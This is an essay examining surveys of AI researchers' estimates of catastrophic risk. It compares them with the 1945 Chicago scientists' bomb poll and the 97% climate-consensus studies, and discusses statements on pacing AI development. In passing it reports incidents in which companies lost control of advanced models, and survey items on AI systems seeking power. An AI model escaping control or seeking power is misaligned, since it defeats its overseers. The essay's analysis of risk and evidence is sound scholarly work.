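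The last two rows of the table weaken Field's interpretation. Empirical risk minimisation is a basic idea in machine learning, yet 43% of these experts barely knew the name, and more of them knew the alignment problem. Researchers evidently do a great deal of machine learning without learning all of its vocabulary, so someone who cannot define "instrumental convergence" may still have met the idea that a machine will resist being switched off. That idea appears in films as well as papers. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is also a weak test because it comes from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, and knowing it partly reflects belonging to the community that reads him.

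Field's survey also doesn't show whether researchers become worried because they learn the arguments or learn the arguments because they are already worried. Both happen among people who take up a safety fellowship. The same ambiguity applies to the higher median among AI Impacts' respondents who had thought most about the subject.

The Harvard event gives some evidence that hearing the arguments matters, although Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave estimates no higher or lower than those who knew little. Afterwards, the 15 people who had known only a little raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, and none lowered theirs. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and 3 points among those with a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same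 estimate and two lowered theirs.

The newcomers and experts in this audience started with similar estimates, but the newcomers should have started much lower if ignorance were the main reason for low estimates. The groups may have matched only because both had chosen to come. The rise among newcomers shows that an hour of argument can shift people who haven't heard it before, not that the argument is right, and some of them may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The small drop among experts, if it is more than chance, would mean that knowing more sometimes makes people less alarmed.

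Disagreement about the technology may matter as much as familiarity with safety terms. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods of machine learning could produce artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does science and engineering better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were much more inclined to think so, averaging 3.57 against 2.40 for academics. In the wider field, 76% of 475 polled members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Someone who holds that view can know every argument about uncontrollable machines and still think the danger is remote. The AI of late 2026 has made that view harder to defend, so answers from early 2025 may not describe what the same people think now.

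### Slowing down or stopping

AI Impacts found in 2023 that 35% of respondents wanted AI to progress more slowly over the next five years and 38% wanted it to progress faster. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (7 November 2026), Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If the samples were comparable, opinion would have changed considerably in three years.

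Several searches failed to find the original survey behind the news report, so its sample, response rate, exact wording and any estimates of risk remain unknown. The report's phrase "slowing or stopping" also combines two very different policies. A result of 50% for slowing and 3% for stopping would fit that description, and so would the reverse. Until someone traces the survey, campaigners should not use it as evidence that most AI researchers want a halt.

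Older results show how much the wording of such a question matters. Field offered four answers to the question of when people should build general intelligence. Twenty-three per cent chose as fast as possible, 28% chose soon, 42% chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7% chose never. So 49% did not want it built soon, but 93% wanted it built at some point. In the UCL survey, according to Tech Brew, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29% supported it, while 51% considered artificial general intelligence inevitable. Opposing the fastest possible pace is a much weaker position than wanting to slow down, since a person could oppose it and be content with the current speed.

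The UCL survey team argued that the range of researchers' views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". The survey's results fit that complaint, since they show neither the enthusiasm of company leaders nor a general wish to stop.

In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, US national security professionals compared their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe with the highest chance at which they would still push for the United States to keep its lead in AI. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the chance at or above their own limit. That group would include someone who estimates 2% and would accept 1%, but not someone who estimates 20% and would accept 30%. The result gives no probability of catastrophe, but it is more useful for a legislator's decision than AI Impacts' medians, which don't show whether respondents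 find their own estimates tolerable.

The respondents to the survey in IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* were not AI researchers. They ranked misuse by adversaries, rather than extinction, as the greatest AI threat to national security, followed by automated disinformation. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said that the recent incidents in which companies lost control of advanced models happened after it closed and would surely have influenced the results.

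### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even specialists in forecasting can misstate a result, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it announced LEAP's early findings in November 2025. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compress years of research into days or weeks and develop new cures for cancer.

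The institute asked the experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. It plans to let the panel judge which scenario the world of 2030 most resembles because nobody can measure that objectively. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the two questions differ, since an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote does not give that candidate a 55% chance of winning.

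The difference can be large. Let *P* be the probability that rapid progress really happens, *a* the share of panellists who would recognise it if it did, and *b* the share who would choose that scenario even if it did not. The expected share of votes is

*V* = *Pa* + (1 − *P*)*b*.

| Panellists choosing "rapid" if it happens (*a*) | Panellists choosing it if it doesn't (*b*) | Probability that fits an expected vote of 23% (*P*) |
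|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The vote share equals the probability only in the first row, where every panelist judges correctly. The experts might have had any of these cases in mind, and the institute did not ask them which one.

The institute changed the wording after the complaint, and its report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Another forum member, titotal, helped bring about the correction and published a full explanation of the error. The revised sentence is true, but clumsier and harder to quote.

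Saeri and colleagues make a similar slip in the introduction to their Delphi study, where they write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That was the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts. The superforecasters, whom most readers would take "forecasters" to mean, gave a median of 0.38%.

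## Two earlier counts of scientists' opinion: the atomic bomb and climate change

People were using scientists' opinions as political evidence long before AI Impacts began surveying conference authors. In July 1945 a laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, polled its staff on how the government should use the new weapon. Writers have cited the results to argue both for and against the bombing of Japan. Since 2004 several teams have counted how many climate scientists accept that people are warming the planet, and "97%" has become one of the best-known figures in the climate debate. That figure has changed little despite years of attacks.

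### A secret ballot in Chicago

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago had solved most of its technical problems by 1944, and its scientists began to discuss what would follow. Many of them had feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered in May 1945. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the government in June to show the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place before any attack on Japan. Five days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, advised that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

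In July Compton suggested a vote to Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory's work under him. Daniels (1945) describes the procedure in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. He took extracts from Compton's letter, marked "Secret", to eight section chiefs and asked them to show the questions to some of their staff. Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope.

| Option | Votes | Share |
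|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective for a prompt surrender at the lowest human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before "full use" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
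| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting two units that Daniels didn't poll. That is more than four times the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and it would meet the medical journals' standards that lilly cited against that survey. The section chiefs had some say in who saw the questions, which could have skewed the vote. But the main problem with the result is the wording of the options, which full turnout wouldn't have fixed.

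The date is also uncertain. Daniels gave it as Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. The 12th was a Thursday, and a vote that day would have come four days before the first test explosion in New Mexico. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog that reproduces the results, also puts the vote before the test, which would mean the voters were choosing how to use the weapon before anyone knew it would work.

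### What a "military demonstration" was

The most popular option, a "military demonstration", is the hardest to interpret. Kirstein (2001), in *False Dissenters*, a study of the Manhattan Project petitions, explains that the term could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but was also a common euphemism for bombing military and civilian targets alike. A "technical" or "test" demonstration meant an explosion that harmed nobody.

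By the time of the vote, the committee advising the president had already recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant or military installation near homes. A scientist who favoured that plan could have chosen option 2, taking it to mean one bomb, a pause for Japan to surrender, and more bombs if it refused. Another could have chosen it while imagining a bomb on an isolated naval base, and been horrified by the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. The United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

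Most of the 69 probably had a limited attack in mind. Options 3 and 4 already covered harmless explosions, so a "military" demonstration in Japan presumably meant hitting something. But anyone who wanted the most effective attack could have chosen option 1, and option 2 distinguished the demonstration from "full use". The ballots don't record how limited an attack these voters meant or how many civilian deaths they would have accepted.

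The options also overlap enough for people to add them up in different ways:

| Statement about the voters | Options added | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted full military use, at least as a last resort | 1, 2, 3 | 87% |
| Did not choose immediate full use | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 85% |
| Wanted some kind of demonstration | 2, 3, 4 | 83% |
| Wanted a demonstration first and full use only if Japan still refused | 2, 3 | 72% |
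| Accepted a bomb on a target in Japan before a new chance to surrender | 1, 2 | 61% |
| Opposed military use of the bomb in that war | 4, 5 | 13% |

The fifth statement assumes that the demonstration would hit a real target. The others follow from the options as Daniels worded them, and a politician could have used them to support opposite policies.

### How Compton and later writers reported the vote

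According to JF Ptak Science Books, Compton was asked on 23 July for an opinion to pass to Washington and replied "My vote is with the majority". Compton added that the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than necessary to bring surrender. No option had a majority, but option 2 came closest, with 46%, and fits Compton's description. To get a majority, Compton had to combine it with another option. Adding option 1 gives 61% for hitting Japan at once in some form, while adding option 3 gives 72% for a demonstration before full use.

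Compton was not neutral, since he signed the panel's advice in favour of direct military use. When he forwarded the Franck group's report in June, he wrote in the covering memo that delay would prolong the war and cause more deaths. Kirstein points out that Compton left out the conditions under which the group would have accepted an attack, such as approval by the new United Nations and by the American public. Byers concludes that Compton meant the memo to weaken the report's effect.

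Later writers made their own errors. The historian Louis Morton, in a study that the U.S. Army (1957) reprinted, wrote that about two-thirds of those polled voted for a preliminary demonstration on a military objective or an uninhabited place. The share was 72%, and Morton may have confused it with the turnout. More seriously, he dated the vote to June and wrote that the government passed these views to Compton's panel, which considered and rejected them. The panel had reported on 16 June, about a month before the vote. Readers of Morton would wrongly conclude that the panel had considered the poll.

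The journalist Greg Mitchell errs in the other direction when he writes, in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, that "over 80% favored a demonstration shot only". Options 2, 3 and 4 do add up to 83%, or 124 people, but 108 of them chose an option that allowed full use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender. Only the 16 who chose option 4 wanted a demonstration alone.

### Szilard's petition

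While Daniels was polling, the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project, was collecting scientists' signatures for a petition opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which went to colleagues at other sites, Szilard compared their position with that of Germans condemned for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and argued that American scientists who kept quiet would have less excuse.

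In the final petition, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, Szilard and 69 others asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. They conceded that the country might "find itself forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs". Kirstein argues that officials and historians have repeatedly mistaken this conditional request for total opposition.

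The signers also disagreed, which the list of 70 names did not show. Szilard told Compton that some of them favoured using the bomb early, because other countries might see delay as an attempt to hide the American monopoly and become distrustful. Others feared an arms race with Russia if the government demonstrated the bomb before settling its policy on arms control.

Even the number of names varies between accounts. Szilard usually said 67 and Morton 64, while one edited collection gives a count of 155. Mitchell says more than 180. The composite list in the National Archives has 70. Kirstein counts 168 different people across all the scientists' petitions, reports and letters of that summer, including two men at the Oak Ridge laboratory who wrote against Szilard and wanted the bomb used without warning.

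A petition records only supporters, so it can't show what share of the laboratory they made up. Daniels's poll does have a denominator. Only 13% of its voters rejected any military use, which makes Szilard's camp look smaller, but his petition didn't reject military use either. Its main condition, that Japan should have a chance to refuse known terms, is close to what the 72% who chose options 2 and 3 wanted, though those voters might have allowed a limited attack first. The poll was therefore good evidence that Szilard's position was common in the laboratory.

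The poll made no difference to the decision. Byers reports that historians believe President Truman decided on 1 June to use the bomb. Szilard's petition reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who kept it for about a week before sending it to the secretary of war's office on 1 August. Officials there saw no point in forwarding it to the White House, and Kirstein finds that Truman never saw it. Compton and Daniels nevertheless wrote in 1948, when they published the poll, that the documents had gone to the White House.

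### How climate science arrived at 97%

The climate studies began with a dispute about whether scientists disagreed. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, read 928 abstracts on global climate change published in journals between 1993 and 2003. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004) reported that 75% accepted, explicitly or by implication, that human activity was causing recent warming. The other 25% dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position. No abstract rejected that view. Benny Peiser, a British social anthropologist, claimed to have found 34 that did, but later withdrew most of the claim.

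For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Doran and Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a short online survey, and 3,146 (31%) responded. When asked whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing mean global temperatures, 82% of all respondents said yes. The famous 97% figure comes from the specialists who worked on climate and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Of the 77 who answered the question, 75 said yes (97.4%).

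Critics mocked a worldwide consensus of 75 people, much as Melanie Mitchell objected to the 81 people behind "half of AI researchers". In both cases the small number is a weaker objection than it seems. If the 77 specialists were a random sample of their field, the true share would very probably lie between 91% and nearly 100%, so the sample was large enough to show overwhelming agreement. Doran and Zimmerman also had good reason to single out specialists, because agreement rose with expertise. Only 47% of the economic geologists, who study things like ore and oil deposits, and 64% of the meteorologists said yes.

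A better objection is that "significant" has no fixed meaning, so somebody who thinks people have caused a third of the warming could say yes. The same problem arose in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), in which John Cook and colleagues returned to counting papers. Volunteers connected with Skeptical Science, Cook's website rebutting climate sceptics, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011.

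| Position on human-caused warming | Share of all abstracts | Share of those taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 66.4% | – |
| Endorsed | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejected | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The 97% figure leaves out the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position on the cause of warming. Cook's team argued that scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept, and checked the ratings by asking the papers' own authors. They got replies from 14% of the authors they emailed, about the same response rate as AI Impacts had in 2023. Those who replied judged that about two-thirds of their papers took a position, and 97.2% of those papers endorsed human-caused warming. This is good evidence that the volunteers hadn't read their own opinions into the abstracts, though authors who agreed with Cook may have been more likely to reply.

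David Legates and other critics applied a stricter test. They counted only papers that explicitly said humans had caused most of the recent warming, and found 41, or 0.3% of the total. Lacking such a statement in the abstract doesn't make the other 99.7% dissent. The economist Richard Tol found faults in the sampling and rating, and put the consensus share nearer 91% after correcting for errors. Cook's team replied that if Tol's correction were right, there would be about 300 papers rejecting the consensus, and nobody had found them. Tol didn't doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported human-caused warming.

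Campaigners overstated the result. The day after Cook's paper came out, Barack Obama's Twitter account announced that 97% of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". Cook's volunteers had rated what abstracts implied about the cause of climate change, not whether it was dangerous.

Krista Myers, Doran and others repeated the 2009 survey a decade later with more precise wording. For *Consensus Revisited* (2021), they received 2,780 replies from Earth scientists and independently confirmed 153 of the respondents as climate experts. Of those experts, 98.7% agreed that the Earth is warming *mostly* because of human activity. Among the experts who had published at least 20 papers on climate change between 2015 and 2019, all agreed.

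### Whether hearing about a consensus changes minds

Campaigners quote 97% because they expect people to accept the scientists' view once they learn that scientists agree. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues tested this in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. In each experiment, some participants read a message about scientific agreement and others didn't. The researchers fixed their methods in advance.

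A single message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the scientific claim itself by 0.12. The average person who had read the message gave a higher estimate of scientists' agreement than about 71% of those who hadn't, and believed the claim more strongly than about 55% of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues call the effects small but think the messages are worth using. Repeating a message may increase its effect, but these experiments measured only one exposure.

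None of the 43 was about AI. The AI figures may have less effect, because "97% of climate scientists agree" gives readers one statement to accept, while "half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" describes researchers who disagree. Readers could take that as a reason to worry or as a sign that the experts don't know. The audience at the Harvard event did raise its estimates, but after an hour of argument about AI rather than a sentence about what researchers think.

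### Preferences, facts and probabilities

The Chicago scientists voted on what the government ought to do. Their answers depended on their values and on military facts that most of them couldn't know. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who sat on the panel with Compton, later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation" (quoted by Morton in the U.S. Army study). The scientists' knowledge of the bomb's power was relevant, but it wasn't enough to determine whether Japan would surrender without an invasion. The AI Impacts question about whether progress should be faster or slower is also about what ought to be done.

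Climate scientists were asked about warming that had already happened. They could check it against temperature records and its cause against the physics of greenhouse gases, and different teams could look for mistakes in each other's work. A count of their opinions summarized that evidence for people who couldn't assess it themselves. The AI researchers who estimated the chance of extinction had arguments, but no comparable measurements.

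One sign that opinion is following evidence is that it converges as people learn more. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, agreement was 82% among all respondents and 97.4% among active specialists. AI researchers show no such pattern. Those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave higher risk estimates than other respondents, while those with the longest careers gave slightly lower ones. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament still disagreed widely after months of debate.

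Missing answers also matter less when a result is nearly unanimous. If climate specialists who agreed were three times as likely to reply to Doran and Zimmerman as those who didn't, the formula used earlier for AI Impacts would put the true share at about 93% instead of 97.4%, which would still support the same claim. Under the same assumption, the share of AI researchers who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell by more than half.

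Respondents to a yes-or-no question must each decide how much is enough for a yes, which is why "significant" caused trouble. Asking for a probability avoids this, but whoever reports the answers must choose a threshold before saying how many researchers are worried. On the 2023 question about the long-run outcomes of HLMI, worried researchers were a majority at a threshold of 5% and a minority at 10%. By contrast, climate experts' agreement stayed at about 97% or higher when Myers's team replaced "a significant contributing factor" with "mostly".

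## Whether a survey can stand for a scientific consensus

The 97% figure for climate scientists could stand in for a consensus because nearly all the specialists gave the same answer and based it on measurements. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk ranged from 0% to 100% and rested only on arguments. Their survey is still evidence, but people use the same few percentages to support four different claims: that some AI researchers are worried, that a large share of those who answered are worried, that the field agrees the risk is serious, and that the chance of catastrophe is about 5%.

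### What each claim needs

To show that some AI researchers are worried, a campaigner needs only some respondents who work in AI and answered sincerely. In 2023, about 1,030 of the 2,704 people who answered the question about the long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues add that one in ten gave them at least 25%, which is about 270 people. The low response rate doesn't weaken the claim that some researchers are worried, because these respondents would still be worried even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero.

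The claim about a large share of respondents also needs a threshold, because 58% gave a probability of 5% or more, while between 38% and 51% gave 10% or more, depending on the wording. And it assumes that probability is a fair measure of worry, which the survey lets us check. Among respondents who read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about machines with slightly wrong goals, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. But they did not in general think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, so their worry was real but fairly mild.

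A survey can show that the field agrees the risk is serious only if its respondents resemble the people who didn't reply, someone specifies how large a risk counts as serious, and nearly everyone puts the risk at or above that level. The 2023 survey does not meet the last condition. If the threshold is 5%, 42% of respondents fall below it. Even with a lower threshold, the published figures show only that at least 64% gave the worst outcome any chance above zero.

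The median answer of about 5% would be a reasonable estimate of the actual chance of extinction if the respondents had shown skill at similar forecasts, or if their errors tended to cancel out. Their record on other forecasts gives little support for either condition.

A median can also mislead because it can be the same whether researchers agree or disagree. Suppose everyone in one group of a hundred researchers says 5%, while in another group of a hundred, forty say 0%, twenty say 5% and forty say 50%. The median is 5% in both groups, but only a fifth of the second group gave that answer. A legislator would learn more by asking the second group why its members disagree so widely than by noting the median. The AI Impacts respondents more closely resemble this divided group. The middle half of their answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points, almost four times the median.

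Researchers may not notice how divided they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although the forecasts ranged widely. This is a good argument for surveys, since researchers evidently can't judge their colleagues' views well without asking them.

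### When agreement is evidence

Even if 90% of the respondents had given the same answer, that might not be a reason to believe it. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), points out that people can agree for reasons unconnected with the truth, such as a shared bias or a common enemy. He argues that agreement is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it, which is likely when three conditions, each a matter of degree, all hold: the people who agree use the same standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the people are socially diverse.

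On shared standards, Miller discusses Steve Fuller's argument that an opinion poll is the typical "accidental" consensus. In a poll, each person answers alone and for private reasons, pollsters don't check that everyone understood the question the same way, and rewording it can change how much agreement they find. AI Impacts did better than Fuller's pollsters because it interviewed people about what the questions meant and tried several wordings. But the median estimate still doubled when the question mentioned losing control of AI.

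A deeper problem is that AI researchers' shared standards don't cover extinction risk. They use the same mathematics to train a network and could quickly settle which of two models scores higher on a test, but they have no agreed method for using that knowledge to estimate the probability of extinction. Many don't even share the vocabulary. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a concept on which many arguments for the risk depend.

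Agreement within a group is stronger evidence when its members have separate lines of evidence. If a group blindly follows a guru, its unanimous opinion carries no more weight than the guru's. Kauk's 241 language models come close to this case. They came from 33 developers in several countries, their estimates clustered around 10%, and 88% of their answers named loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. No group of human researchers has come so near to a consensus on the question, but the models' agreement is poor evidence because overlapping training text explains it better than knowledge does. Human respondents may also share sources, and a thousand people who had read the same essay would supply only one line of evidence. Nobody can tell how many lines the human respondents had, because the survey did not include a question about the basis for their estimates.

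A large and varied group can also be wrong together. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers, when the usual cause was a bacterium. Miller lists several pressures that favoured the mistake: a prominent scientist's paper had seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for life than from those cured by one course of antibiotics.

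The AI Impacts survey does best on social diversity. It included few women or specialists in AI ethics, but respondents came from many countries, and those in universities and in companies gave the same median. Miller, however, wants diversity in order to rule out that a common interest produced an agreement, and here researchers disagreed within each group. The matching medians show only that the dispute isn't between industry and academia.

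### Where respondents did agree

Respondents agreed much more widely about research. Grace and colleagues report that 70% of the 1,329 people asked in 2023 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016.

The majority in favour of more safety research would remain even with considerable non-response bias. If people who hold that view were 1.5 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be 61%, by the formula used earlier for missing answers. They would have to be more than 2.3 times as likely to reply for the true share to fall to half.

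The agreement is wide partly because the question defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at making systems more capable. Its examples included long-term existential risk, but also making models easier to interpret, formal verification and policy research. Someone who cares only about unreliable medical software could answer "more". A campaigner can cite the 70% in support of a larger budget for safety research in general, but the figure doesn't show how much of that budget respondents would spend on preventing extinction.

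Respondents also broadly agreed about how AI systems would behave. Of those asked, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% thought the same about systems frequently surprising people. 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. But the median respondent thought it less likely than not that even some of the leading systems in 2043 would take actions to gain power, the trait that matters most in arguments about extinction. Grace and colleagues remark that one of the things respondents agreed on most was how uncertain the future is.

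### What precaution needs

The best case for citing the survey is partly that, as Grace argues, the answers refute the belief that nobody in AI is worried. A few famous names could do that too, but a survey can also show how far the worry extends. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the harshest assumption considered earlier, nearly one in five of those invited would still give at least a 10% chance.

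Precaution doesn't require a consensus. Suppose ten radiologists look at a shadow on an X-ray. Four put the chance of cancer at 10% or more, three put it at 5%, and three say it isn't cancer. The radiologists disagree, but almost any patient would want a biopsy.

I think this argument is sound, but it supports less than campaigners often want. Radiologists have seen thousands of shadows and found out later which were tumours. And a biopsy is cheap and gives an answer, whereas a worldwide halt to AI development would be very expensive and might not work. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, *e* the fraction of that chance that a precaution removes, and *c* its cost as a fraction of the cost of the catastrophe. The precaution is worth taking if

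*pe* > *c*.

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe and *e* the fraction of that risk a precaution removes. If *p* is 5% and *e* is one half, the precaution is worth taking as long as it does no more than 2.5% as much harm as the catastrophe would. If it drives development into secret laboratories and makes matters worse, *e* is negative and the precaution isn't worth taking. The survey collected estimates of *p* but not of *e*. Its closest question to the overall tradeoff was about the best pace of progress, and respondents split almost evenly between slower and faster. More research, which 70% of them wanted, is the option that resembles the biopsy.

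Disagreement among researchers is much more useful to campaigners if they ask for proof of safety rather than try to prove danger. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. The survey shows that researchers do not agree the technology will be safe, since 38% of respondents give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The spread of answers is evidence against a consensus that the risk is serious, but it is also good evidence that there is no consensus on safety. A survey cannot settle whether developers should have to wait for such agreement, because that is a question of values.

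It is also unclear what the awaited consensus would look like. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that would relax its limits once a council of experts approved. If governments asked the council for the likelihood of extinction over the next 25 years, they might disagree with its answer, or care more than it does about unemployment, and resent being bound by it. Finke's alternative is to give the council a list of specific technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, whose solution would make development safer. This would partly provide Miller's shared standards, since experts can agree on whether someone has solved a stated problem. The survey's median would be a very poor basis for relaxing the limits, since it hardly changes when opinions do.

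### Borrowed authority

The best case against citing the survey is that its respondents' special knowledge is about building AI systems, and none of them had a tested way of turning it into a probability of extinction. People defer to experts who know something they don't, and "2,778 scientists" and "5%" together suggest that the respondents have special knowledge of the extinction risk. A legislator who has learnt to trust the 97% figure on climate will naturally extend the same trust to the 5%.

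Finke's otherwise careful paper shows how researchers' guesses and a signed statement can be turned into a claim about the technology itself. It describes AI as carrying "a substantial probability of human extinction given unrestricted continued development" and cites the survey and the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction. The survey's direct questions combined extinction with disempowerment and did not mention unrestricted development, and the 2023 statement contains no probability.

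This objection defeats the claim that the chance of extinction is about 5%. It doesn't defeat the claim that many researchers are worried, which doesn't depend on their skill at forecasting. The objection also applies to reassurance. If nobody in the field can estimate the risk, the quarter of respondents who answered 0% in 2022 had no special authority either, and neither do a company's own scientists when it quotes them to show that the danger is negligible. So I would accept both cases. A campaigner can fairly cite the worry and the lack of agreement about safety, but should present the 5% only as a description of what people answered.

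### Statements and official syntheses

A survey is one way to find out what a field thinks, but an odd one, because respondents speak only for themselves. Miller, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to letting it stand as the group's view. Two committees can have the same members, and one can adopt a position without the other adopting it. None of the 2,778 respondents agreed to defend the 5% estimate on behalf of AI research.

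People who sign a statement, as hundreds did with the one-sentence warning of 2023, do commit themselves in public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Official syntheses instead review the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote one of these, the second *International AI Safety Report*, as part of a process that governments began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

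| | Who took part | What each person endorsed | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 respondents | Their own answers | The views of the 85% who didn't reply |
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Hundreds of signatories | Extinction risk as a global priority | How large each signatory thinks the risk is; how many people declined |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,171 employees | A request for tools to control the pace | How many colleagues declined; who would slow down now |
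| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Over 100 experts | No particular sentence | How many of them agree with any given finding |

A short statement can attract signatures by leaving out the points on which signers disagree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two could both sign the one-sentence 2023 statement. Miller describes a similar case, the document adopted at the 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo. By one account, delegates could act as if they agreed because key terms such as "family planning" meant different things to different people. Such agreement can be enough to start a policy, but it can't show that a claim is true.

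*Pacing the Frontier* is more specific. Its signatories say there is "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who know more about unreleased systems than most conference authors do. Comments from 76 signatories show how much their reasons differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and wants to slow it down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, sees a US-backed effort as vital to "the liberties of the free world". John Schulman of Thinking Machines hopes the statement will establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. These differences hardly matter when the signatories are making a request, but they would matter if somebody cited the 1,171 names as evidence of how large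 the risk is.

We can't know what share of the companies' staff signed. Social pressure could have discouraged people from signing or encouraged them to, for instance because their chief executive had signed. The signatories also all come from one industry. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of studies that all turn out to have been funded by tobacco companies. The evidence looks the same, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. AI employees who warn about AI are mostly speaking against their employers' interest, which makes them more credible than the tobacco researchers. A critic could answer that an international limit would hold back their employers' competitors too.

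The *International AI Safety Report* has the most demanding procedure. More than 30 people wrote it, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a full draft, as did senior advisers and representatives of companies and civil society. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to take the AI Impacts survey. Arvind Narayanan was also a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, though both think governments should ignore such estimates. People who disagree about whether a probability of extinction means anything could still work on one account of what AI systems do and how they go wrong.

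Readers of that account can follow the evidence, which no survey or petition allows. But a synthesis can make a field look more united than it is. Miller describes how leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses in a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues run less risk of this. They warn that their report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, or even of Bengio, who chaired it. They also leave open whether AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue or speed up dramatically. They recommend no particular policy, but describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave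 people exposed to serious harm.

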